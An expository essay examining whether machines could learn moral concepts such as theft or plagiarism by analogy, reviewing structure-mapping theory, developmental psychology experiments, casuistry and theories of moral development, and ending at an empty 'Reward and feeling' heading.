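# Can machine learning acquire moral concepts through analogy, as people do?

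## What would it mean to learn a moral concept by analogy?

Moral concepts are the concepts people use to judge conduct, such as wrong, theft, fairness and cruelty. Children acquire many of them, mostly without hearing a definition. Instead they get fragments, such as the time a boy at nursery grabbed a truck and its owner cried, a story about a fox who cheats his friends, a parent's sharp tone, the word "stealing" used for acts that look nothing alike, and half-understood rules like "ask first". A common view of moral learning is that people fit these fragments together by analogy. They notice that a new situation has the same pattern as one they can already judge, and in time the pattern becomes the concept. Machine learning also works from examples, which raises the question of whether a machine could acquire moral concepts in the same way.

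Comparing machine learning with human learning makes it easy to confuse three things: drawing an analogy, having a moral concept, and having acquired that concept by drawing analogies. A learner might have a moral concept without ever having drawn an analogy. Saying that it acquired the concept by analogy is a claim about its history, and good performance today is weak evidence for that claim.

### Having a concept

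A concept is, roughly, what lets a mind treat different things as cases of one kind and draw conclusions from that. A much more exact definition is hard to give without taking sides. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala notes that theorists use the word for different things. He loosely defines a concept as a point or region in a conceptual space, where lower-level concepts at least partly define higher-level ones. Theft, for example, is a region that contains shoplifting and bicycle theft, and it depends on lower-level concepts such as owner and permission. The definition suits neural networks, which place their inputs in something like a space. It is also broad, since almost any cluster of similar cases would count as a concept.

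Some moral concepts both describe and evaluate. To call a man cruel is to condemn him and also to report that he made someone suffer and did not mind, or even enjoyed it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones like wrong, which carry a verdict and very little description. This matters for analogy because cases of a thick concept share more than a verdict. Theft, for example, involves an owner, a taker, a thing and a missing permission, and a learner can look for the same arrangement elsewhere. Breaking a promise and kicking a dog are both wrong, but they have little else in common that a learner could use to draw an analogy.

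Having a concept also comes in degrees. A learner needs only a good memory for examples to sort familiar cases correctly, such as judging that shoplifting is stealing and taking a birthday present is not, but needs more to extend the concept to cases that nobody has labelled. In *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori (2026) told children about a girl, Sally, who gives a computer game some information, part of it about herself (the street she lives on) and part of it general (houses have kitchens). They asked 90 children whom the information belonged to, and another 128 who should be in charge of it. Younger children answered much the same for both kinds of information. From about the age of eight, children chose Sally more often for the personal facts than for the general ones, though nobody had pointed out the difference. These older children had extended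 the concept of ownership to something intangible.

Explaining a moral judgment takes more than having the concept, and adults who plainly have the concept often fail to do it. Sotala retells a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Most people immediately say that this was wrong, then offer reasons that the story rules out, such as birth defects. It would therefore be unfair to require a machine to give reasons before crediting it with any moral concept.

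A learner who can sort familiar cases under a concept still needs to know the reasons behind it to extend it when circumstances change. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise every flight across the country would have exposed the operator to countless suits for trespass. Sotala argues that someone who had learned only that owners control the air, and not why anyone cared, could not have worked out that this control could be limited with little harm to the owners.

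### Four steps

The best-known account of analogy is structure mapping, a theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. An analogy, on this account, is a match between two situations that rests on shared relations and not on shared appearance. (Being red is a property of one thing; belonging to someone is a relation between two.) The familiar situation is the source case, the new one the target case. People prefer matches in which the relations hang together, one causing or explaining another, to a scatter of separate likenesses. Learning by analogy then takes four steps:

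1. Recall. The target case brings a source case to mind.
2. Pair. The learner lines up the relations of the two cases, so that each person or thing in the source has a single counterpart in the target. Programmers have written this step out as a matching algorithm.
3. Carry over. Something the learner knows about the source, for instance that the taker ought to give the thing back, becomes a guess about the target, and she checks the guess against whatever else she knows.
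4. Keep. She remembers the pattern that the two cases share, without the details of either, and has it ready for next time.

Only the last step makes analogy a way of acquiring concepts. A lawyer can recall an earlier case, match it to the current one and carry over its conclusion without learning a new concept.

Applying a rule differs from analogy because it needs no source case. A person who holds that stealing is taking someone's property without permission checks those conditions one by one. This is quick when the conditions are clear, but harder when the person must decide whether something like an idea counts as property. Judging by surface similarity is also different, because it compares objects, words or settings and ignores the relations between them. A child who judged that way would suspect theft whenever a toy changed hands in a nursery, even as a gift, and would miss thefts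 that didn't involve toys.

In everyday life all three procedures tend to give the same answer, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Far analogies, in which source and target have little surface similarity, are the informative cases, but even there a learner could be using a rule that covers both. The procedures probably mix. A half-remembered rule can guide the pairing, and a rule may have come from analogies that someone drew long ago.

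### The toy and the idea

Suppose a child knows that taking another child's toy without asking is stealing. At school she meets a pupil who presents a classmate's idea as her own, and she has to decide what to make of it. If the toy comes to mind, the pairing goes like this:

| Relation | The toy | The idea |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had it first | The girl had the toy before the boy did | The classmate thought of the idea |
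| Someone else takes it up | The boy plays with the toy | The pupil presents the idea |
| The owner gave no permission | Nobody asked the girl | Nobody asked the classmate |
| The taker gains | The boy has a toy | The pupil gets the praise |
| The taking leaves the owner without it | The toy is gone | Fails: the classmate still has the idea |

The failure matters because the loss connects the other relations in the toy case. The taking causes the loss, the loss explains the tears, and handing the toy back puts things right because it reverses the loss. Without the loss, not much of a theft remains. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026), in *The Property in Intellectual Property*, make the general point that copying an intellectual work leaves the original unchanged, so theories of ownership built for physical things fit ideas poorly.

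The child could give up the analogy and conclude that copying is fine. She could also ask whether the classmate has lost anything besides the idea. The classmate has lost some credit. As Darcy and colleagues observe, an audience can give full credit for an idea only once, so any credit the copier gets reduces the creator's share. If the toy is matched with the credit instead of the idea, the broken relation holds again, because the pupil has the credit and the classmate goes without. A child who gets this far has the notion of taking credit, which the toy case did not contain.

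Real children do seem to care about credit in roughly this way. *Whose idea is it anyway?* (Shaw and Olson, 2014) found that children aged six to nine accept it when someone retells another person's story and names the source, but object when the reteller claims the story. They thought giving the credit to a third person was just as bad as keeping it, which suggests that the creator's loss bothers them. The other rows of the table have support too. *Children Apply Principles of Physical Ownership to Ideas* (Shaw, Li and Olson, 2012) found that children aged six to eight decide who owns an idea as they decide who owns an object, by who had it first, and that they treat control over permission as a mark of ownership in both cases. The same children did not think anyone could own a common word.

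None of this shows that children learn the concept by analogy. Olson and Shaw (2011), in *'No fair, copycat!'*, found that children of five and six think worse of someone who copies a drawing than of someone who draws an original one, while those of three and four do not. Many children start school at about that age, and teachers there forbid copying. The British Psychological Society's account of the study left open whether the change comes from general cognitive growth or from exposure to such rules. The University of Washington's *No one likes a copycat, no matter where you live* (2014) describes the same dislike of copying by the age of five or six in the United States, Mexico and China, although China passed its first patent law only in 1984, so the pattern is not limited to one legal culture. But schools in all three countries may well have rules about copying, and a child who had only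 absorbed such a rule would pass most of these tests.

A child who learns about credit from the case of a taken toy also has to learn a good part of it from somewhere else. Silver and Shaw (2017), in *No Harm, Still Foul*, asked adults about a student who finds an old, nameless notebook of love poems in the gutter and publishes them. The poet abandoned the notebook long ago, so there is hardly anyone to steal from. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the student "did something morally terrible" was 5.28 when he put his own name to the poems and 2.74 when he published them anonymously. In a further experiment, people condemned a plagiarist even though his act benefited the original author. Silver and Shaw think people object to the plagiarist gaining a reputation he has not earned, and nothing in the toy case corresponds to that. The objection may come from a second source case,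 such as a lie, though Silver and Shaw also report that dislike of lying does not fully explain it. Karabegovic, Blatt and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule*, proposed that people assign credit by whether the idea suggests competence, whether it inspires gratitude, and who had it first. Only the last has an obvious counterpart in the toy case.

The broken relation affects how adults judge copying. Darcy and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of Americans considered infringement of physical property a serious offence and 40% thought the same of intellectual property. Many people who would never steal an object download music illegally. The musician keeps the song and, usually, the credit for it, so matching the stolen object to lost credit, which supported the classmate's complaint, does not support the record company's.

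An earlier analogy of this kind gave English the word *plagiarism*. Seo (2009), in *Plagiarism and Poetic Identity in Martial*, identifies the Roman poet Martial as the first classical poet to apply *plagiarius*, a word for a kidnapper, to someone who steals verses. He stood to lose little money, since Rome had neither copyright nor royalties (*Martial's Poetics of Plagiarism*). Seo argues that Martial treated his books as material goods that people could buy or steal, which is one way to make an idea more like a toy. English speakers can now use the concept without knowing anything about kidnappers, which is the keeping step on the scale of a language.

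### Casuistry

People have long used comparison with clear cases as a deliberate method. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which proposes guiding AI systems with collections of judged cases, traces the name "casuistry" to theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries. A casuist begins with a paradigm, a case on which everyone agrees, and moves to cases progressively less like it, asking at each step what has changed and whether the verdict still holds. From the stolen toy she might move to a toy that a child borrows and never returns, then to a drawing that someone traces, then to the pupil and the idea. In American common law, judges similarly decide new cases by their likeness to old ones, and principles emerge from the accumulated decisions.

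Casuistry acquired a bad name because critics thought it open to manipulation, and the toy example shows how. Someone defending the pupil can compare the idea to a song instead of a toy, since nobody minds when one child learns a song from another and sings it at home. The choice of source case settles much of the argument, and casuistry has no procedure for making that choice. Its defenders can fairly reply that rules have the same problem, since someone must decide which rule applies. Feng and colleagues mention later writers who want to revive casuistry in moral education and in medicine, where abstract principles often do not settle complicated cases.

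Casuistry is a limited model of how people learn moral concepts, because the casuist already knows what theft is and wants to decide which borderline cases count. Her practice shows that analogy can extend a moral concept, but it doesn't show whether analogy can teach one to somebody who has none.

### How a machine learns from examples

A machine-learning system is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest arrangement, engineers show it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this perhaps billions of times. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished system follows. A system trained on thousands of short stories labeled "stealing" or "not stealing" may do well on new stories. It may have learned the relation between owner, taker and permission, or just as easily that stories containing the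 word "grabbed" are usually labeled "stealing". We can't tell which from its score alone.

Training can move a system beyond surface similarity. Sotala describes a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from reward. Its network represented some Space Invaders screens as similar because they had similar expected scores, even though they looked different, and it separated screens that looked alike but had different expected scores. This still falls short of analogy, because two screens with the same expected score need not share any structure.

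A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually the next word or piece of a word, and in most cases then trained further to follow instructions. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text and changes the model's weights, so what the model learns there persists. In-context learning happens later and doesn't change the weights. The model picks up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt and continues it, but the pattern is lost in a new prompt unless the user supplies it again.

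The four steps of analogy fall on both sides of this division. A model could recall a source, pair relations and carry over an inference while handling a single prompt, but keeping the pattern would require a change of weights or some external memory. Pretraining does change the weights, but nobody sets out source and target cases for the model, and it is an open question whether anything that happens in pretraining counts as analogy. Pretraining text also contains moral concepts that people have already formed, in dictionary entries for "plagiarism", school honour codes and long quarrels about who stole whose joke. A language model that calls the pupil's act taking credit may have worked it out from the toy case, or may be drawing on what thousands of people have already written about that very situation. The child has heard other people talk too, so the difference is one of degree, though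 a very large one.

### Three disputes

An early statement of the problem appears in the summary of a project by Kaj Sotala, published by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, recommended a $20,000 grant for the project. According to the summary, AI systems will have to understand human values in order to respect them, and for that they need concepts similar to ours. The project would therefore investigate whether they can learn concepts as people do, with a focus on "moral concepts", those through which people define moral values. The plan included a literature review and some experiments with deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Rane, Bruna and colleagues later argued similarly in *Concept Alignment* that shared concepts should come before shared values.

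The summary does not mention analogy. The mechanism Sotala had in mind was reward. In the 2016 paper that came out of the grant, human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has previously been rewarded. This account competes with the fragments-and-analogy view, or possibly complements it, and it raises the dispute about how people come to have moral concepts. Everyone agrees that children end up with such concepts and can extend them. Psychologists have to settle whether children build them by comparing cases or get them through reward, instruction or something inborn, and the findings about copycats are compatible with several answers.

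Asking whether a machine learns moral concepts "as people do" also requires a theory of how people learn them, detailed enough to show when a machine is learning differently. Sotala acknowledged that his own framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions. If theories of moral development are no more specific, a machine's success or failure would do little to settle whether it learns as people do.

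The dispute about machines concerns both what present systems can do and what any system could do. The abstract of an earlier paper by Sotala, accepted by a 2015 workshop, lists several obstacles to human-like concepts in AI: human thought depends on having a body, evolution has left vestiges in human cognition, concepts are social, and a person's representations are hard to compare with a machine's. Engineers might overcome some of these, for instance by building robots or systems that grow up among people. Anyone who claims that machines could never close the gap has to show that no amount of data, computation or redesign could remove the obstacle they point to.

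## Do people learn moral concepts by analogy?

Recalling a source case, matching it to the target, carrying over a conclusion and retaining the pattern are separate achievements, so psychologists can study each on its own. They have done so since about 1980, mostly with puzzles and stories that have little to do with morality. Fewer experiments use moral stories, and those tend to test what people understand of a story or how they judge a dilemma, which is easier to measure than whether they have learned a concept.

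### How adults use analogies

The best-known experiments use a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, found that only 8% of 50 students thought of this unaided. Another 47 students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so he splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together. When the experimenters suggested that this story might help, 76% of these students proposed converging rays.

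The suggestion mattered a great deal. In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their memory, and then tackled the puzzle. It was solved by 11 of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, but by only 3 of the 15 who were not told. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those 3 had noticed the connection, although the two groups remembered the story equally well. When students had memorised only the general's story, 7 of 17 solved the puzzle without a hint. These groups were small and worked on a single puzzle, but Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that people did significantly better with the hint.

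Surface similarity is often what brings a source case to mind. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had people read a set of stories, including one about a hawk named Karla. A hunter shoots at her with arrows that have no feathers, she offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Days later the participants read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Another story about a bird readily reminded them of Karla, even if its plot worked differently. A story about a small country that sells computers to its attacker, and gets a promise of peace in return, reminded them of her much less often. Yet when the same people rated how soundly one could reason from one story to the other, they favoured the pairs with matching relations. Gentner and Rattermann (1991) take this kind of result to mean that people distinguish several types of similarity, and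 that one type is more useful for memory and another for inference. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, researchers later disputed the general claims that people often fail to recall useful cases and that surface features govern what they recall.

If recall does work like this, a child who knows the case of the stolen toy well may never think of it when a classmate copies an idea. But someone usually helps her. A parent who asks "How would you feel if someone did that with your truck?" supplies the source case, much as the experimenters did. Poor recall is therefore a weak objection to the view that people learn morality by analogy, although it means that other people often choose the analogies.

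The keeping step seems to depend on seeing more than one case. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who extended experiments in which people read two stories with the same solution, describe how a person could form a general rule, or schema, from several examples and apply it to a new problem more successfully than the examples themselves. On this view, analogy can be a way of learning rules. Someone who has compared a few thefts may come away with a rule and no longer need the cases.

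### From objects to relations

When asked how a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds say both are round and fluffy, while adults say both can hold water and release it later. Young children match objects but increasingly match relations as they grow older, a change Gentner calls the relational shift. Gentner (1995) cites a study by Billow in which children of five or six could interpret metaphors based on similarities between objects, but did not interpret relational metaphors correctly until they were between ten and thirteen.

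A child may understand a metaphor but lack the vocabulary to explain it. Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, avoided this problem by having children act out stories with toy animals. The 72 children, half aged eight to ten and half about four to six, listened to each story and acted it out until they had it right, then acted it out again with new animals. Sometimes each new animal resembled the one it replaced, and sometimes it resembled none of the old ones. In the hardest version, a new animal resembled an old one that had played a different part. If the original hero was a chipmunk and his friend a robin, the new hero might be a zebra and the new friend a squirrel, so a child who matched the animals by looks would give the squirrel the hero's part.

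Half the children in each age group heard stories with a unifying moral. These stories began by giving the hero a relevant trait, such as the chipmunk's jealousy, and ended with a lesson about it. The other children heard the same events with no lesson and a neutral trait, such as good looks. Misleading animals caused more mistakes at both ages. The moral made no significant difference to the younger children. It helped the older ones, but the effect was significant only when the animals were misleading. Older children who heard the moral could retell the story accurately whichever animals were in it. Some corrected themselves aloud, including one who realised that the greedy animal had to be the one stuck in the well, because he had eaten too much.

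This is good evidence that a connected system of relations helps people draw analogies, as structure mapping predicts, but weaker evidence about moral learning. Jealousy and greed are thick concepts, and a child who works out that the greedy one must be in the well already knows what greed is. Here a moral concept helped children draw an analogy, but supporting the view that people learn morality by analogy would take evidence that analogies help them learn moral concepts.

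The ages at which children learn moral concepts also raise a difficulty for the analogy view. Children of five and six already think badly of copycats, and many moral concepts come earlier. If children could not match systems of relations until about eight, they could not have learned these concepts from analogies of that kind. Gentner and Toupin leave open whether the younger children lacked the ability or were just unfamiliar with the relations in the stories. The second possibility would fit the analogy view much better, because a four-year-old knows a good deal about who had the toy truck first and who said she could use it. She might match those relations long before she can match the ones in a story about jealous chipmunks.

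Practice with easy comparisons may also help children make hard ones. Kotovsky and Gentner (1996), in *Comparison and Categorization in the Development of Relational Similarity*, showed children a row of three shapes, such as a large circle between two small ones, and asked which of two other rows was more like it. Only one of those rows kept the symmetry. Four-year-olds did fairly well when size made the pattern in both rows. When they had to match a pattern of size with a pattern of shading, such as a dark square between two light ones, they did no better than chance. But four-year-olds who had first worked through a series of easy comparisons did better on the hard ones.

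A casuist's series of cases builds in the same gradual way. A child could conceivably get from theft to plagiarism through such a series, if each case were similar enough to the last for her to see the likeness. But Kotovsky and Gentner used circles and squares, and recognizing symmetry does not commit a child to any moral judgment.

### The moral of the story

Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who warned that children deprived of stories would be "anxious stutterers in their actions as in their words". Adults tell children moral stories in the hope that they will apply the lesson elsewhere, but children are rather bad at finding the lesson.

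In 1999 Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues tested third-graders, fifth-graders and university students. In one of their stories, a character stops for petrol, pays, receives too much change and gives the extra money back. Participants then had to pick the new story with the same theme. One option shared the petrol station, another the main character, and a third the actions (the character pays a restaurant bill and gets change). In the correct option, someone returns sweets that do not belong to him. Older participants did better, and the gap between third and fifth grade remained after the researchers allowed for reading comprehension. Walker and Lombrozo (2017) report in *Explaining the moral of the story* that the children most often chose the story with the same actions, and that the third-graders did no better than chance.

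Children who chose the restaurant had matched a sequence of relations between people, such as paying someone and receiving change. They missed the relation that gave the story its point, which was that the character gave back what was not his. Researchers usually describe this choice as a preference for surface content, but that is not quite right in the terms of structure mapping, because paying and receiving change are relations too.

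Training does not easily fix the problem. Walker and Lombrozo describe a programme in which third-graders spent 14 weeks studying the themes of stories. Afterwards, the children could state the morals they had discussed in class but could not find the moral of a new story. In another study, five-year-olds watched a television programme in which characters come to accept a dog with three legs. When asked for the lesson, children said that you should be kind to three-legged dogs. That rule is reasonable, but it is too narrow to help a child decide how to treat a new classmate with a stammer.

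Narvaez (2002) uses results like these in *Does Reading Moral Stories Build Character?* to argue against the assumption that children build moral literacy by reading or hearing moral stories. Readers differ in skill, background knowledge and moral development, so they take different things from the same text. Dehghani draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He attributes the children's errors to the relational shift, and suggests that a child who hears a story many times will come to see its theme as she understands relations better. That is quite possible, since children do ask for the same story over and over. But the experiments tested children shortly after they met a story, so they cannot show what years of repetition would do.

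Walker and Lombrozo found that explaining a story's events helps children learn its lesson sooner. They read 48 children aged five and six a picture book. In one of the books, the tall people of a town laugh at a boy named Jocko and later befriend him. Twice during the reading, they asked half the children to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and the other half just to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"). The children then did four tasks, such as saying what they had learned and choosing a new story with the same lesson. Those who had explained events scored 2.7 out of 4 on average, and the others scored 1.8. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the difference was probably not just due to closer attention.

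A second experiment, with 96 children, added a group whom the experimenter told the lesson at those two points. The explainers averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the children who were told the lesson and 2.9 for those who only confirmed events. Brief instruction therefore does not account for the gain in this experiment. This is some evidence against the view that children learn morals mainly because adults state them, though two sentences from a stranger are a weak substitute for years of being told to share.

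It is less clear that analogy accounts for the benefit of explaining. The children explained one story and had no second case to compare it with until the test, so they may have formed a general rule from that story and then applied it. Explaining also didn't help with every task. In one task in the first experiment, children chose between a new story about Jocko with a different lesson and a story with the right lesson about Jenny, a girl who walks on her hands. Both groups performed at chance. This was the task in which surface similarity conflicted with the lesson, as it does in any far analogy.

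The children also may not have learned anything new about morality. Most five-year-olds have heard that they should be nice to people who are different. Another book taught that good things come to those who wait, which is advice about patience more than a moral concept. A child could have known all the lessons already and needed help only in seeing which one the story was about.

### Stories of sacrifice

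Adults who grew up with a moral story may still use it to judge new dilemmas. Dehghani asked 199 Iranians to list cultural and moral stories. Leaving aside religion and politics, the most popular ones all praised sacrifice. He chose three. In the first, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win the prize money and buy a house, and he loses on purpose. In the second, a boy soldier dies stopping an enemy tank. In the third, which every Iranian child reads at school, a farmer finds a railway line blocked by a landslide, sets fire to his coat and stands in the path of a train to warn the driver.

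In the experiment, the participants, 364 Iranians and 48 students at Northwestern University in the United States, read new dilemmas modelled on these stories, not the stories themselves. One version changed only the surface details, replacing the farmer and the train with a man with a torch and a bus heading for a collapsed bridge. Another kept the farmer and the train but changed the structure, so that the station manager could reroute the train and standing on the track would bring fame and possibly a cash prize. A third changed both. The stories of the wrestler and the soldier also had a fourth version, which changed the characters' roles or loyalties. Dehghani expected Iranians to favour sacrifice when a dilemma kept the structure of the familiar story, but expected no such pattern among Americans, who did not know the stories. The table gives the share of each group who chose sacrifice,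 with Iranians first and Americans second.

| What changed | Wrestler | Boy soldier | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 83% / 7% | 50% / 33% | 83% / 46% |
| Structure only | 65% / 0% | 32% / 17% | 56% / 37% |
| Both | 82% / 0% | 45% / 25% | 47% / 48% |
| Roles or loyalties | 68% / 0% | 30% / 22% | not used |

The farmer dilemmas fit the prediction well. The other two fit it only partly, because changing both surface and structure should have discouraged sacrifice but hardly did. Dehghani suspects that those versions reminded Iranians of other stories about sacrifice, while the farmer's story has one standard form. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after seeing the results.

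Recall was much better than in most laboratory studies. Between 87% and 98% of Iranians named the farmer's story, depending on the version they read. People do seem to find the right source case when it is a story they have known since childhood.

An Iranian could also have answered this way without using the story, simply by believing that sacrifice is for serious need. The structural changes make the sacrifice less admirable or less useful. In the changed wrestling dilemma, the opponent wants the prize to buy his mother expensive clothes, and in the changed farmer dilemma, the passengers can be saved without anyone standing on the track.

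The Americans were included to rule this out, but there were only about a dozen of them for each version of the first two dilemmas. Almost none wanted the wrestler to lose in any version, perhaps because they thought of throwing a match as cheating, so the share who did could hardly fall. On the boy soldier, their answers varied across versions much as the Iranians' did, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant.

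Dehghani argues against the suggestion that Iranians were just expressing a general respect for sacrifice. Of the participants who named structural similarities between the wrestling dilemma and the old story, 92% chose sacrifice, while 71% of those who named structural differences chose winning. But participants listed the similarities and differences after choosing, so some may have been looking for reasons to support their choice.

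Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues (2009), in *Analogy and moral decision making*, report two experiments of this kind and conclude that the two groups responded differently because of their access to stories with a similar structure. Even if they are right, the Iranian participants were about 18 on average and had known what sacrifice was for years, so the result concerns how they used a concept they already had. The stories may well have taught them the concept originally, but so may the teacher who explained the farmer's story to the class.

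### Treating like cases alike

People can also use one case to correct their judgment of another. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012). Someone judges one act wrong and another acceptable, then notices, or hears from somebody arguing with her, that the two cases are alike. She looks for a morally relevant difference, and if she can't find one, she is under pressure to revise one of the judgments. She doesn't have to be able to state a principle that covers both cases.

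Peter Singer's argument about famine relief is a familiar example. Most people think it would be terrible to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining one's clothes, but fine to buy new clothes with money that could have saved a child abroad. Singer asks what the morally important difference is. Distance does not seem to be one, and many readers who can't find one feel they ought to give more.

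This resembles the first three steps of analogy, except that the person has already judged the target case. Unlike the child puzzling over the copied idea, Singer's reader has a view about buying clothes, and the pond gives her a reason to doubt it. Campbell and Kumar's account thus explains how people can argue each other out of settled opinions, which carrying a conclusion over to an unjudged case does not explain.

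The analogy does not determine which judgment a reader should revise. She could restore consistency by deciding that the drowning child is not her problem either. Few readers do, presumably because they feel much more strongly about the drowning child than about the other case.

The account also seems to presuppose moral concepts. A child needs at least some grasp of theft to see that the owner's permission matters and the colour of the toy doesn't. Campbell and Kumar describe people who can already make moral judgments. A learned rule such as "rescue people when it requires little sacrifice" could also produce some of the same revisions. Still, enough revisions might change a concept. A man who applies "cruel" only to the treatment of people may end up with a wider concept after one argument about dogs and another about pigs.

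### Learning a concept from cases

The clearest example of children learning a new concept from examples comes from biology. As Walker and Lombrozo recount, Brown and Kane (1988) gave four-year-olds examples of mimicry in caterpillars, rats and beetles. Children who had to explain why a caterpillar would want to look like a snake, and then explain the second example, were more likely to apply the idea to the third. Few four-year-olds know about mimicry beforehand, so these children probably learned something new. Even here, explaining the examples may have helped as much as comparing them.

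None of the moral experiments shows that people learn a new moral concept by analogy, because none established that the participants lacked the concept at the start. A better test would begin with a moral concept that most children of a given age lack, perhaps conflict of interest. One group of children could compare two cases side by side, such as a girl who judges a drawing contest that her brother has entered and a referee whose son is playing. A second group would see the same cases on different days, with nothing to suggest a connection, and a third would hear only the rule. Some weeks later, all three groups would judge new cases, including one that looks quite different but has the same structure (a shopkeeper who recommends the brand that pays him) and one that looks similar but lacks that structure (a girl who judges a contest among strangers).

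If the children who compared cases did best, comparison would have taught them something that neither the cases nor the rule taught alone. If those who heard the rule did just as well, analogy would be one of several ways to learn moral concepts, and perhaps not the usual one. Observing children at home can't settle this, because a parent who points out that two cases are alike usually also says whether they are right or wrong.

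## Is there an agreed model of how people learn morality?

Analogy may be only one of several ways in which people learn morality. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed many, and they disagree about what a child starts with, what she learns from and what she ends up with. Some theories try to explain the reasons people give, others the rules they follow, and others how much they care about one another, so two theories that seem to conflict may both be right.

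### Stages of reasoning

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published an early and influential study of children's moral judgment in 1932. He asked children about the rules of marbles and told them pairs of stories. In one pair, a boy accidentally breaks fifteen cups, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children often said that the boy who broke fifteen was naughtier, while older children considered what each boy was trying to do. Piaget concluded that small children treat rules as fixed commands from adults, and that they learn by playing and arguing with their peers that people make rules and can change them by agreement.

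Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended this work to adolescents and adults. He asked people whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford, then scored their reasons rather than their answers. In the earliest of his six stages, a child thinks stealing is wrong because thieves go to prison. At later stages people appeal to what others will think of them, then to the law, and finally to principles they would want everyone to accept. On this account, a child starts with self-interest and a general ability to reason, learns from arguments that her current way of thinking cannot settle, and ends with a way of justifying moral judgments.

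The best evidence for the stages comes from Kohlberg's own group, which followed 58 American boys for about twenty years. The boys generally moved up one stage at a time and seldom went back. Hardly anyone reached the final stage, and Kohlberg's group eventually stopped scoring it. The bigger weakness is that the method measures what people can say about their moral judgments, which children surely find even harder to explain than adults do. The stages also don't explain how anyone learns what theft or cruelty is, since a person at any stage could have both concepts.

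The shift from outcomes to intentions that Piaget described may not be universal either. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, the weight people give to each seems to vary with the person and the context, and some scholars consider this weighting a major difference between cultures.

### Early distinctions

Elliot Turiel, who had studied with Kohlberg, asked young children simpler questions and got more sophisticated answers. According to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), researchers in this tradition ask how serious an offence is, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether the rule applies to everyone everywhere. From the age of about three or four, children tend to say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if she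 allowed it.

Turiel thinks children build up separate notions of morality and convention by noticing, over many episodes, what acts do to people. They see that a child who is hit cries, but that nothing bad happens when a child turns up in pyjamas until an adult objects. This contradicts Kohlberg, whose youngest children seem unable to tell what is wrong from what adults punish. A difference in method may explain much of the conflict. Turiel asks children whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it, while Kohlberg assesses the reasons they give for their judgments, and a four-year-old can say that an act is still wrong long before she can give a good reason.

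Critics object that most of these studies used playground offences. Adults who consider other harms, such as a ship's officer flogging a sailor centuries ago, often think the wrongness depends on the period and on who gave permission. Children may therefore learn that certain familiar harms are wrong everywhere, without having a general category of moral offences.

### An inborn moral grammar

Suppose a boy makes a classmate cry to create a diversion. Another boy sets off the fire alarm, knowing that this will make a classmate cry, but her tears play no part in his plan. Many people judge the first boy more harshly, although few parents explain the difference between using a harm as a means and merely foreseeing it. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, thinks that such distinctions must be innate. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he says that every normal person has a moral grammar, "a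 complex and largely unconscious system of moral rules, concepts, and principles".

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from scratch, so much of it must be innate. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and Mikhail applies it to morality. He argues that children's moral judgments follow subtle distinctions. The praise and blame that children hear would fit many other rules equally well, and adults rarely state the right ones. Since children nonetheless settle on similar rules, something in them must have excluded the alternatives. On his account, they start with most of a moral grammar and need experience only to adjust it to their own society.

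There is good evidence that children learn moral rules from limited input. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites recordings in which parents seldom teach young children moral rules explicitly, and mostly just say "no!" or "don't!" when they do. Yet three-year-olds understand rules in some detail and can learn a new one from a single episode.

These facts show that children must prefer some rules to others before they have enough evidence to choose between them, but not that the preference is specific to morality. A general habit of favouring simple or narrow rules might also explain it. Moral rules also differ widely between societies. Partington and colleagues quote an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A nativist can treat this as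 local adjustment, as with languages, but the theory explains less as it leaves more to adjustment.

### Reward and feeling

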